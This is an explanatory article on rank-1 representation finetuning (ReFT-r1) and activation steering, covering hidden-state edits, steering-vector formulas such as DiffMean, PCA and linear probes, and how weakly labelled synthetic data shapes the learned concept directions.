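# Rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1) and weakly supervised activation steering

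## Background: hidden states, directions and low-rank edits

Rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1) is a method for controlling what a language model writes. It changes the model's hidden states, the numbers computed on the way from a prompt to the next word, and leaves the weights unchanged. The change is along a single direction, learned from easily obtained labels that mark whether a whole response refers to a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The same direction can also be used to detect the concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method together with a benchmark for comparing ways of controlling models.

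Activation steering is the general name for edits of this kind. The supervision is "weak" because each label describes a whole text, while the method has to score single words within it. Steering methods differ mostly in the elementary linear algebra they use.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of d numbers. A stack of layers then processes these lists. A token's list after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer, a vector h of length d. In LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta (2023) that much of the early work used, d is 4,096. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by a matrix and turns the result into a probability for every possible next token.

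Each layer computes an update and adds it to the hidden state, so the hidden state after layer 20 is the token's starting vector plus the updates from all twenty layers. This running sum is called the residual stream. If someone adds an extra vector at layer 10, it stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and the later layers compute their own updates from the altered sum.

An intervention is a rule for altering hidden states. *ReFT* (Wu, Arora, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines an intervention by a layer, a set of token positions, and a function Φ that replaces the hidden state at each of those positions with a new one. The choice of positions matters in practice. Some methods edit the hidden states of only a few prompt tokens, while others edit those of every token, including the tokens the model generates.

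### Directions, and why concepts might have them

A direction is a vector w of length 1 in the same d-dimensional space as h. The dot product h·w (the sum of the products of matching entries) is the coordinate of h along w, which measures how far h extends in that direction. Multiplying this number by w gives the projection of h onto w, the part of h that lies along w. The remainder, h − (h·w)w, is perpendicular to w.

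For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (1, 2), the coordinate of h along w is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. The projection is (1.32, 1.76), and the remainder is (−0.32, 0.24). The coordinate of h along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is 0.4.

If the rows of a matrix R are r directions at right angles to one another, they span a subspace, and the entries of Rh are the r coordinates of the hidden state h in that subspace. The rank of an intervention is the number of independent directions along which it can move a hidden state. A rank-1 intervention can move h only along one line.

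The linear representation hypothesis is that models encode high-level concepts as directions, or small subspaces, in the space of their hidden states. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses furriness as an example. If a hidden state has a large projection onto a furriness direction, the model is representing the input at that layer as strongly involving furriness. A hidden state has coordinates along thousands of directions, and a trained model uses many of them.

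The oldest evidence comes from word vectors. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) recounts that subtracting the vector for "women" from the vector for "men" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", as expected if both pairs differed by the same step along a gender direction. More evidence comes from linear probes, which are classifiers that score a hidden state by its coordinate along one learned direction. These simple classifiers can often recover a property of the text, such as whether the output will be in French.

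For steering, the hypothesis consists of two claims, one about detecting a concept (reading) and one about controlling it (writing). The reading claim, in the version that *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) tests, is that the coordinate h·w rises steadily with the presence of the property in the text. The writing claim, in the definition that *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) adopts, is that moving a hidden state along the concept's direction raises the probability that the attribute holds. Neither claim guarantees the other. For example, a coordinate can track a concept even if no later layer uses it, in which case pushing along that direction does nothing helpful.

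In 2023, Park, Choe and Veitch tried to unify probing and steering with a causal inner product. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes this as a way of measuring angles and lengths under which the probing and steering directions coincide. The method multiplies the final hidden states by one matrix and the model's output word vectors by a matching one, chosen so that the model's probabilities do not change. The causal inner product is then the ordinary dot product in the new coordinates. This construction applies to the final hidden states, but steering usually edits earlier layers. ReFT-r1's design assumes that a single vector can serve both purposes in those layers too, which is an empirical question.

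The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) treats the linear representation hypothesis as the theoretical basis of activation steering in general. That basis is somewhat loose. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the name covers a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they count as equivalent. A steering method only needs a direction for the target concept and a layer where moving the hidden state along that direction has the intended effect, so it can work even if the full hypothesis is false.

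### Steering, prompting and finetuning

If someone wants a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer, they can add an instruction to the prompt, which changes only the input. They can also finetune the model on examples of such answers, which changes the weights. Or they can steer it by editing its hidden states while it runs, which leaves the input and weights unchanged. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the usual reasons for steering: prompts are brittle and need a lot of manual trial and error, while finetuning is expensive and makes changes that are hard to audit. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) add that steering is reversible, since switching off the edit restores the original model exactly. On AxBench, however, most steering methods performed well below prompting and finetuning.

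Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common way to finetune a model without updating every weight, freezes a weight matrix M and learns two thin matrices A and B. An input x then produces xM + xABᵀ instead of xM. Since this equals x(M + ABᵀ), one can add ABᵀ to M after training, and the adapted model runs as fast as the original. LoRA cannot act directly on the residual stream, which has no weight matrix to adapt. ReFT-style edits of hidden states have to intervene in the computation on each run, which slows the model, though only slightly if they change only the prompt's hidden states.

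In a historical appendix to *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues trace steering back to work on word vectors between 2013 and 2016, followed by work in computer vision. In 2016 Larsen and colleagues averaged a network's internal vectors over images with some visual attribute, subtracted the average over images without it, and used the difference to control what an image generator produced. The same method applied to text gives DiffMean, one of the standard steering vectors today. Subramani and colleagues brought steering vectors to language models in 2022. They trained the vector to maximize the probability of a chosen output, and offered it as an alternative to compute-intensive finetuning and unreliable prompt search. In 2023 Turner and colleagues steered an agent that solved mazes. From late that year interpretability researchers took up steering for AI safety, often with vectors that needed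 no training, and soon afterwards others began to treat it as a general substitute for finetuning that takes less compute. ReFT-r1 descends from this last line of work and also from Subramani and colleagues' method, since it too learns its vector by training on desired outputs.

Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns without labels to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training penalises it for using many at once. The dictionaries behind AxBench's concept lists have about 16,000 to 131,000 entries per layer. Each entry has an encoder vector, which is used to compute how active the entry is in a hidden state, and a decoder vector, which the entry contributes to the sum. Other language models then write a short description of each entry from texts that activate it. To steer with an SAE, one searches the descriptions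 for the wanted concept and adds the matching entry's decoder vector to the hidden states. The advantage is that nobody has to choose the concepts in advance, but as Bao and colleagues point out, someone still has to pick the right entry afterwards, and the dictionary may not contain the concept at all.

### From swapping a subspace to adding a vector

The formulas for editing hidden states come from the interchange intervention, an experiment that interpretability researchers designed to find which part of a hidden state carries a given piece of information, not to control the model. They run the model on one input, replace a hidden state with the one the model computed at the corresponding place for a different input, and check whether the output changes accordingly. For example, the first input might be "The key on the table" and the second "The keys on the table". If the model continues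 the first sentence with "are" after the swap, the swapped state carries the grammatical number of the subject.

Swapping the entire hidden state is a blunt test, because it also carries over everything else about the second sentence. A distributed interchange intervention swaps only the coordinates in one subspace. With b for the hidden state of the base input, s for that of the source input, and R for the matrix of the subspace's r perpendicular unit directions, the edited state is

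b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb).

Rs and Rb are the coordinates of the source and base states in the subspace. Their difference is how far the base state has to move within the subspace to match the source, and Rᵀ turns that difference back into a vector of length d. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the base is (1, 2), with coordinate 2.2 along w = (0.6, 0.8), and the source is (5, 0), with coordinate 3. The difference is 0.8, so the edit adds 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, 0.64) to the base, giving (1.48, 2.64). This vector has the source's coordinate along w but keeps the base's perpendicular coordinate of 0.4. The edit does not use the source's perpendicular coordinate of −4.

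The experimenter does not know the right subspace beforehand. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues developed, looks for the R that makes the expected output ("are", in the example) most probable after the swap. If a small subspace works reliably across many pairs of inputs, that is evidence that the model keeps the information there.

Wu, Arora, Wang and colleagues noticed that one small change turns this test into a tool. A person who wants to control a model has no source input to copy from, but can learn what the coordinates ought to be. Replacing Rs with a learned expression Wh + b, where W is an r × d matrix and b is now a list of r learned numbers, gives low-rank linear subspace ReFT, or LoReFT:

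h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

Because the rows of R are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, the new coordinates in the subspace are exactly Wh + b. The edit doesn't change the hidden state along any direction perpendicular to the subspace. Training adjusts R, W and b so that the model assigns high probability to the desired outputs when the edit is applied. The model's weights stay frozen.

A learned coordinate, unlike a swapped one, need not resemble anything the model produces on a real input, and the edit may work by a route that the model would not otherwise have used. The *ReFT* paper acknowledges that the method's power may come from creating new causal pathways or from changing the strength of existing ones, and leaves the question to later work. LoReFT's learned subspaces are therefore not necessarily interpretable just because the method was developed from an interpretability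 experiment.

A simpler variant, DiReFT, drops both the subtraction of Rh and the requirement that the directions be perpendicular and of unit length:

h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b).

In DiReFT, W₁ computes r numbers from the hidden state, and W₂ᵀ maps them back to d dimensions. This is very close to LoRA applied directly to the hidden state. DiReFT allows the same edits as LoReFT, although its formula looks less restrictive. LoReFT's subtraction can be absorbed into W, since Wh − Rh is just another matrix times h, and any set of r directions can be replaced by mutually perpendicular directions that span the same subspace. Training moves through these possible edits differently under the two formulas, and DiReFT trains faster but usually scores slightly lower.

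Now take away more. If W₁ is zero, the edit no longer depends on the hidden state, and what remains is a fixed vector W₂ᵀb. With r = 1 it is a fixed multiple of one direction, and the whole formula shrinks to

h + αw.

This is the classic steering vector. The user chooses the steering factor α, which sets the size of the push. Many older methods fit the same formula and differ only in how they obtain w. In activation addition, for instance, w is the difference between the hidden states for two contrasting prompts. ReFT-r1 also uses a similar formula, but during training the size of the push depends on how strongly the text already activates the concept.

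### Adding, setting and removing

A hidden state h can be edited along a direction w in three basic ways. Adding αw raises the state's coordinate along w by α. Setting replaces that coordinate with a chosen value c, giving h + (c − h·w)w. Removing the direction is the special case c = 0, which leaves h − (h·w)w. For a single hidden state, some α always gives the same result as a given c, so adding and setting differ only when the same rule is applied to different tokens. The table applies each rule to the earlier state (1, 2) and to a second state, (−2, 1).

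| Edit along w = (0.6, 0.8) | State (1, 2), coordinate 2.2 | State (−2, 1), coordinate −0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add 3w | (2.8, 4.4), coordinate 5.2 | (−0.2, 3.4), coordinate 2.6 |
| Set the coordinate to 3 | (1.48, 2.64), coordinate 3 | (0.04, 3.72), coordinate 3 |
| Remove the direction | (−0.32, 0.24), coordinate 0 | (−1.76, 1.32), coordinate 0 |

The perpendicular coordinates (0.4 for the first state, 2.2 for the second) stay the same in every row. Adding keeps the two states 2.6 apart along w, so a token with more of the concept than its neighbour still has more of it afterwards. Setting the coordinate removes that difference and guarantees the final value, while adding can overshoot on a token that already scored high.

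Researchers use several variations on these rules. In their 2023 work on representation engineering, Zou and colleagues included an operator that adds the vector multiplied by the sign of the current coordinate, which pushes each hidden state further toward the side it is already on. Wu, Yu and colleagues remove a direction only where the coordinate is positive. Under their rule, the state (1, 2) loses its projection and the state (−2, 1) stays the same, presumably because a negative coordinate doesn't indicate that the concept is present. Removal takes out only the component along w, so if the model also encodes the concept along other directions, that part remains.

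The available comparisons disagree on whether it is better to add a vector to a hidden state or to set the state's coordinates in a subspace. In an ablation, Wu, Arora, Wang and colleagues trained simplified versions of LoReFT on arithmetic word problems. With LLaMA-7B, adding a learned constant vector gave an average accuracy of 31.3% over four test sets, and setting the coordinates to learned constants gave 37.1% with the same number of parameters. With LLaMA-13B, the figures were 39.5% and 47.4%. Full LoReFT, in which the target coordinates depend on the hidden state, reached 42.6% with the 7B model and 49.6% with the 13B model.

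The SAE experiments in *AxBench* suggest the opposite. Some earlier work on SAEs had set a dictionary entry's activation to a fixed value, which is called clamping. Because the SAE's reconstruction error is added back, clamping is equivalent to adding the decoder vector to the hidden state, multiplied by the difference between the target and current activations. *AxBench* compared this with simply adding the decoder vector. On its overall steering score, which runs from 0 to 2, adding averaged 0.165 and clamping 0.088. The gap was wide on the smaller of the two models (0.177 against 0.063 at one layer) and had nearly closed at the later layer of the larger one (0.140 against 0.120).

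These results conflict less than they seem to. In the arithmetic test, the direction and the target value were learned together. In the SAE test, the direction was fixed beforehand, and the target was one of fourteen multiples of the entry's highest recorded activation. An SAE also measures the activation with one vector and moves the hidden state along another, so clamping does not strictly set a coordinate as the table defines it. All the SAE scores were also poor. The safest reading is that neither operation is better in general, and that performance depends a good deal on whether the direction was trained for the operation.

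### Counting parameters

A steering vector for LLaMA-7B consists of 4,096 numbers. Rank-4 LoReFT at a single layer needs two matrices of 4 × 4,096 entries plus four offsets, or 32,772 parameters. Rank-4 LoRA on a single square weight matrix of that size needs 32,768, so LoReFT's formula doesn't save parameters compared with LoRA's. The difference in parameter count comes from how many places each method edits and at what rank. In the comparisons by Wu, Yu and colleagues, steering vectors have rank 1, while LoReFT and LoRA have rank 4 and act at four layers. LoReFT therefore has about 32 times as many parameters as one steering vector. The benefits and possible drawbacks of the extra rank for steering have to be measured.

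The main claim of *ReFT* (2024) was that its methods needed 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. On LLaMA-7B, one of these methods, LoReFT, trained parameters equal to 0.031% of the model's total, compared with 0.826% for LoRA. LoReFT averaged 80.2% on eight tests of commonsense reasoning, compared with 74.7% for LoRA, but it did worse on arithmetic, with 42.6% against 46.9%. *ReFT* suggests the arithmetic scores may be lower because long chains of reasoning weaken the effect of an edit made only to the prompt's hidden states.

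The LoRA scores came from earlier publications rather than new runs, although LoReFT kept its lead on commonsense reasoning when both methods had the same amount of training. More importantly, LoReFT's advantage in parameter count depends on which method it is compared with. The same paper also compares it with VeRA, a variant of LoRA that trains fewer parameters. On RoBERTa-large, a small older model for classifying text, VeRA trained 0.017% of the parameter count and scored 87.8, while LoReFT trained 0.014% and scored 88.0. Training fewer parameters also does not necessarily make the model faster to run, because LoRA's additions can be merged into the model's weights and LoReFT's cannot.

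A low parameter count is also a poor guide to how much a vector can make a model do. In one experiment, *ReFT* trained a rank-1 edit with a constant target, 4,097 parameters in all, and applied it to the last token of a short prompt at one layer of LLaMA-7B. The edited model reproduced up to the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* without a mistake, and this worked at most layers. For random tokens, the limit fell to about 128, so the vector was probably in large part triggering recall of a book that the model had already memorised. But the model had not memorised the random tokens, and they are not a concept in any ordinary sense. The formula for a rank-1 edit does not tie its direction to a concept, so any such link has to come from the training data and the objective.

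## Weak supervision: finding a direction from labels on whole texts

A method that learns a steering vector from data has to identify which hidden states involve the concept. The most direct supervision would be a label on every token. In "We walked across the Golden Gate Bridge. It was longer than we expected", an annotator would mark the bridge's name and then have to decide whether "across" and "It" also count. At the other extreme, a sparse autoencoder learns its directions without any labels. Weak supervision falls between the two, training on labels that are cheap, machine-made, or coarser than what the method has to learn.

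Wu and colleagues call ReFT-r1 "weakly-supervised" in the abstract of *AxBench* and say in the methods section that it learns from "supervised data". Both descriptions are fair. Every training text has a label, 1 if it was meant to contain the concept and 0 otherwise, but the label covers the whole response and records only which request produced it. A language model wrote the positive responses. The paper lists no step for checking that the concept appears in them, and nobody marks where it appears. The responses average about 100 tokens, so 72 positive ones supply about 7,000 tokens but only 72 labels.

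### The training data for one concept

The paper's running example is the Golden Gate Bridge. The vector is meant to steer Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B, two open models from Google, and most of the data comes from gpt-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. The pipeline works as follows:

1. gpt-4o-mini decides whether the concept belongs to text, code or mathematics. The bridge belongs to text.
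2. The pipeline draws instructions at random from a pool for that genre. The text pool comes from a public collection of general requests, such as a question about why people choose private schools. The other pools hold Python exercises and school word problems.
3. For the positive examples, gpt-4o-mini answers these instructions while working in the bridge. Its prompt asks it to avoid copying words from the concept's description where possible, and to stay related to the concept even if the answer is then not fully coherent.
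4. For the negative examples, the Gemma model answers other instructions with no mention of any concept. These come from all three genres (70% text, 15% code and 15% mathematics), and the same negatives serve every concept, which saves generation costs.
5. For evaluation only, the pipeline adds hard negatives. gpt-4o-mini lists words related to the concept, looks for other senses of those words, and checks that the senses don't overlap with the concept. It then writes a response that uses a word in its other sense. For the bridge, one such word could be "suspension", in a response about a pupil's suspension from school.

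Each concept gets 144 training examples, half positive and half negative, and about 72 test examples, depending on how many valid hard negatives exist. Wu and colleagues estimate the cost at about $0.008 per concept, so data for all 16,000 concepts in the largest set they released would cost about $130. The $0.008 figure is close to 144 times their price for one generated example, so it seems to exclude the computing time for training the vectors.

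### How many examples a concept needs

Wu and colleagues also tested how small the training set could be. They trained ReFT-r1 for ten concepts on eight set sizes, from 6 examples (three positive and three negative) to 144, with three random seeds each. At the earlier layers, detection and steering both improved with more data. On the larger model, the trend for detection was less clear. Past some threshold both scores levelled off, which suggests that many concepts need less than $0.008 of training data. But the test covered only ten concepts, all from lists of SAE entries, which tend to describe particular words or narrow topics.

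Broader concepts may need much more data. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained linear probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive text scores above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The probes made half of their eventual improvement with a median of 22 examples for each of the first two concepts and 164 for instruction following.

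Some concepts needed more examples because their training sets had to cover more kinds of conversation. For a single kind, such as replies that refuse a request without good reason, 7 to 11 examples of that kind were typically enough for half the improvement, whichever concept the probe was for. The concepts differed in how well a probe trained on one kind worked on the others. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation had an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, but for instruction following the AUROC was 0.80, so the training set had to include many kinds of failure.

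The generator's prompt also has to specify which kinds of examples to write. When it contained just a definition and one example, the instruction-following probes reached an average AUROC of only 0.71 with 590 conversations, compared with 0.98 for probes trained directly on the evaluation data. AxBench's generator likewise gets little more than a description of the concept. That is probably enough for the Golden Gate Bridge, since mentions of it are much alike, but it might not be for a property with many unrelated forms. The probe results come from a preprint by a single independent researcher and measure only detection, so the numbers don't transfer directly to steering.

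### Four formulas

Four of the methods in *AxBench* turn these texts into a direction without training on the model's output. H⁺ denotes the hidden states of all tokens in the positive examples, and H⁻ those in the negative examples, all from one layer. Each token gets the label of its text, including the tokens of the instruction, as the formulas are written. Many of these labels must be wrong. A language model processes text from left to right, so the hidden states of the instruction can't contain anything about a bridge mentioned only in the response.

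DiffMean subtracts one average from the other:

w = mean(H⁺) − mean(H⁻).

DiffMean assumes that the concept is the only consistent difference between the two sets. Suppose that a share p of the tokens in positive texts carry the concept, which shifts their hidden states by d on average, and that all other tokens have the same average as the negatives. The DiffMean vector is then p·d, so the mislabelled tokens shorten it without changing its direction. AxBench rescales every DiffMean vector to length 1 anyway, so the only remaining effect is some extra noise.

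Coarse labels make DiffMean much less accurate when positive texts also differ slightly but consistently from negative ones in a way unrelated to the concept. If that difference shifts every positive token by e, DiffMean gives p·d + e. If d = (10, 0) and e = (0, 1), the concept's effect on a token is ten times the size of the unrelated one. When every positive token carries the concept, DiffMean gives (10, 1), which is within 6 degrees of the right direction. When only one token in ten does, it gives (1, 1), which is 45 degrees off.

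Im and Li (2025) give a theoretical argument for DiffMean in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. Given pairs of a positive state h⁺ and a negative state h⁻, they look for the fixed vector v that minimises the average squared distance between h⁻ + v and h⁺. Setting the derivative to zero gives the mean of h⁺ − h⁻, which equals the difference between the two means. In their multiple-choice tests of seven behaviours on a Llama chat model, this vector also gave the target answer a higher average probability than the alternatives on every behaviour. However, the theorem is about matching hidden states, so if the positive texts share an irrelevant quirk, the optimal v will reproduce that too.

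Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the direction along which a set of points varies most. AxBench applies it to the positive examples alone, after subtracting their mean. The result is the unit vector w that maximises

Σ ((h − mean(H⁺))·w)², summed over all h in H⁺.

PCA works here only if the concept is the largest source of variation among the positive tokens' hidden states, ahead of grammar, topic and position in the sentence. It also depends on the mislabelled tokens, which are in positive texts but don't carry the concept. If every positive token carried the concept equally, subtracting the mean would remove it. When a share p of the tokens is shifted by a distance D, the variance along the concept's direction is p(1 − p)D², which is largest when half the tokens carry the concept and small when hardly any do. Subtracting the mean also removes any quirk that shifts every positive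 token equally, so PCA avoids DiffMean's bias, but it can't distinguish the concept from other sources of variation.

Linear artificial tomography (LAT), from the 2023 work on representation engineering by Zou and colleagues, applies PCA to differences. It splits the hidden states of all the examples into random pairs and scales each difference to length 1:

δ = (hᵢ − hⱼ) / ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖.

The direction w is then the top principal component of the δs. The scaling stops a few very large differences from dominating. LAT assumes that the concept accounts for more of these differences than anything else, which is a strong assumption when the labels are on whole texts. LAT forms the pairs without using the labels, so if a tenth of the positive tokens carry the concept and the two sets contain equally many tokens, only about one pair in ten contrasts a token that has the concept with one that doesn't.

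PCA and LAT also leave the sign of w undetermined, because w and −w describe the same line. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, uses the labels to choose the sign, flipping w if the positive texts have a lower average coordinate along it than the negative ones. It also offers versions of PCA for matched pairs, where the result can depend heavily on how the pairs are processed. Im and Li consider an ideal case in which every positive state equals its negative partner plus the same vector. The mean difference recovers that vector exactly, but PCA on the differences finds no direction because the differences are all identical. One of EasySteer's versions instead subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, which puts them on opposite sides of zero, and PCA then recovers the shared direction up to its sign.

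The last of the four is the linear probe. It turns a token's coordinate into a probability with the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and training minimises the average over tokens of

−y log σ(h·w) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(h·w)),

where y is the label that the token inherits from its text. The probe assumes that one direction separates the positive tokens from the negative ones. At w = 0 every probability is one half, and if the two sets are of equal size, the first training step moves w exactly along the DiffMean direction. Im and Li point out that later steps can carry it far away, especially when there are few examples.

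Wrong labels affect the probe differently from DiffMean. A word like "the" has label 1 in texts about the bridge and label 0 elsewhere. If nothing distinguishes the two cases, the probe minimizes its loss by predicting a probability near one half for the word, and tokens about the bridge still score higher. But most tokens are ambiguous in this way, so the probe can lower its loss a lot by finding any cue that separates the two sets of texts, including who wrote them.

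A probe may still separate the two sets better than DiffMean does, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out. The paper compares DiffMean with logistic regression (the kind of probe described here) and linear discriminant analysis, another standard classifier, on 36 datasets. Steering was more reliable on datasets where the positive and negative states lay further apart, whichever of the three directions was used to measure the separation. A dataset's quality may therefore matter more than the choice among reasonable formulas for finding the direction.

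Other work reduces the mislabelling by changing what the label applies to. Checkervarty's probes score each token and combine the scores into a weighted average that favours high ones. Training compares only this average with the label, so a positive text needs just a few high-scoring tokens. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark for the safety effects of steering, by default uses only the last token's hidden state from each training prompt. This avoids labelling individual words but could easily miss a bridge that the text mentions once in the middle.

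### Starting from the description of a trait

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in work with Anthropic in 2025, apply DiffMean to character traits such as sycophancy. The procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models from human preferences. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reuses the pipeline and gives its numbers.

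The pipeline first generates five instructions that encourage the trait, five that encourage its opposite, and 20 training questions. Pairing every instruction with every question gives 100 positive and 100 negative prompts. The model to be steered then answers each prompt ten times, producing 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative responses. A judge model scores every response for the trait and for coherence, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The pipeline discards all responses with a coherence score below 0.5, positive responses with a trait score below 0.5, and negative responses with a trait score above 0.5.

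Two later replications show the remaining steps. *Persona Matters* (2026) averages the hidden states over the tokens of each response, then, at each layer, subtracts the mean for the negative responses from the mean for the positive ones. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) does the same for traits such as "playful" and "acerbic", using Claude Sonnet 4 to write the trait's description, the contrasting instructions and the judge's rubric. Its 240 fixed questions range from ethics to everyday advice so that no single subject dominates. Averaging within each response first gives long and short responses equal weight, whereas AxBench's version of DiffMean gives every token equal weight.

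This is still weak supervision because the label covers the whole response and no person assigns it. But the judge catches responses in which the instruction failed, a check that AxBench's pipeline lacks. A label on a whole text also seems to suit a trait better than a landmark, because an answer can be sycophantic from start to finish.

Traits are unevenly distributed across the tokens of a response. Heyman and Vandeputte took responses a model had written when instructed to be sycophantic, and computed the hidden states of their tokens with and without that instruction in the prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction changed some tokens' hidden states a lot and others' hardly at all. They saw similar patterns for other traits and models. Averaging over the whole response therefore mixes tokens that the instruction affects strongly with many that it barely affects.

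### How the generator's habits get into the direction

The unrelated difference e in the DiffMean example has several likely sources in AxBench's training data. gpt-4o-mini wrote all the positive responses and Gemma wrote all the negative ones, so a direction that represented "written by gpt-4o-mini" would fit the training labels perfectly even if it had nothing to do with bridges. The positive responses also share a slightly forced quality, because their prompt more or less invites the model to insert an unrelated subject. Genre is another source, since the positives come from the concept's own genre and the negatives come from all three. For a programming concept, all the positives are seeded with coding tasks, compared with 15% of the negatives, so the resulting vector will probably point partly towards code in general.

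Wu and colleagues were aware of such biases and included a baseline classifier that uses only word frequencies, so it can exploit the statistical regularities of generated text. It came close to the best methods at detection, with an average AUROC of 0.914 against 0.942. Some of that success must be legitimate, since "bridge" and "San Francisco" are good evidence that a text is about the Golden Gate Bridge. Still, a high detection score is weak evidence that a vector has captured more than vocabulary.

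At test time, the hard negatives help expose a vector that detects only gpt-4o-mini's style. Because gpt-4o-mini wrote them too, such a vector would score them as highly as the positives. But training doesn't use them, so nothing discourages a method from learning that style. The steering score might not reveal the problem, because a response that mentions the bridge in gpt-4o-mini's style can still be fluent and on topic.

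One remedy is to let the same model write both sides, as the persona-vector pipeline does. This removes the difference between writers but can introduce a difference in instructions. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, the hidden states come from a run in which the instruction to show the trait is still in the context, so the difference of means may include a component for having received that instruction as well as one for the trait. Another remedy is to match the two sides more closely, for example by pairing each training prompt with one harmful and one harmless reply. Most of Checkervarty's tests for harmful replies use such pairs, so a probe that responds only to the topic scores no better than chance on them.

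*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) proposes a signal-to-noise ratio for judging, before any steering, whether a dataset has produced a good direction. The ratio is the squared length of the DiffMean vector divided by the total variance within the two classes. Across six models and 38 datasets of multiple-choice questions, it correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the vector shifted the model's answers. In artificial hidden states built with a known true direction, it had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely DiffMean matched that direction.

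The ratio might not detect a generator's habits, though. In the artificial data, the irrelevant features varied at random, independently of the labels. A habit that appears in every positive text and no negative one would lengthen the DiffMean vector without adding to the variance within either class, so it would raise the ratio while making the direction worse.

### Choosing concepts beforehand or finding them afterwards

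SAEs avoid this problem because they don't need texts written to order, but they still rely on language models to describe their entries. Wu and colleagues see a trade-off in which their own approach requires people to know the concepts in advance and have a good generator of examples, while SAEs require accurate descriptions of their entries. They partly blame the poor results of SAEs in *AxBench* on descriptions that focus on single words and miss more abstract features.

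The supervised approach is usually more convenient for someone with a particular concept in mind. Adding a concept takes another 72 positive examples and one more training run, without changing the existing vectors. The approach is much less useful for discovering which concepts a model uses, since it can only return directions for the concepts on the list.

Wu and colleagues also combined the two approaches by using their labelled examples to choose SAE entries. For each concept, they picked the entry whose activations best separated the positive texts from the negative ones, instead of the entry whose description matched the concept. The entries chosen this way were much better at detecting the concept but slightly worse at steering.

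## ReFT-r1: one vector trained to detect a concept and to produce it

DiffMean, PCA, LAT and the linear probe compute a direction from hidden states without using the output the model produces when steered along it. ReFT-r1 steers the model with its vector during training and adjusts the vector according to the effect on the output. It also uses the vector to score the tokens of the text. Those scores set the steering strength, so one round of training can produce a vector for both detection and steering.

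### The activation and the edit

A ReFT-r1 vector w has one entry for each entry of the hidden state (2,304 for Gemma-2-2B and 3,584 for Gemma-2-9B), and training keeps its L2 norm at 1. The method trains no other parameters, but each concept needs its own vector at each layer. Wu and colleagues report results for layers 10 and 20 of the 2B model and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model.

The concept activation of token i is

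zᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ·w),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. During training, ReFT-r1 computes this activation for every token in the text, takes the mean m of the k largest, and moves every token by that amount along w:

hᵢ + mw.

Suppose k = 2, w = (0.6, 0.8), and a text has four tokens with hidden states (1, 2), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0.5). The two largest activations are 2.2 and 1.2. Their mean is m = 1.7, so the edit adds 1.7w = (1.02, 1.36) to every token's hidden state.

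| Hidden state | Coordinate along w | Activation | State after the edit | Coordinate after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | 2.2 | 2.2 | (2.02, 3.36) | 3.9 |
| (2, 0) | 1.2 | 1.2 | (3.02, 1.36) | 2.9 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (1.02, 2.36) | 2.5 |
| (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 | 0 | (0.02, 1.86) | 1.5 |

The last token has an activation of zero, but steering moves it as far as the others. A rank-1 version of DiReFT would instead compute the size of each token's edit from that token's own hidden state. With the same vector w for reading and writing, the edit would be hᵢ + zᵢw, which would strengthen the concept where it is already present and leave the last token unchanged. But to make the model mention the bridge in an answer about private schools, the edit has to move tokens that have nothing to do with bridges.

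### The loss

Each training example consists of an instruction x and a response y. The loss for one example is

−Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₍before t₎; edited) + λ Σ zᵢ,

where the first sum runs over the tokens of the response and the second over the tokens outside the top k.

The first term is the language-modelling objective. At each position, the edited model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. In a response about private schools that suddenly turns to the Golden Gate Bridge, the unedited model gives "Golden" a very low probability, so an edit that makes the bridge more likely greatly reduces the loss there. The loss is summed over all the tokens in the response, including the ordinary words, and an edit that disrupts the grammar increases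 the loss on those words more than it reduces the loss on the bridge's name.

The second term penalizes activations outside the top k, with a weight λ that the experimenter sets before training. In the example, the tokens outside the top two have activations of 0.8 and 0, so the penalty is 0.8λ.

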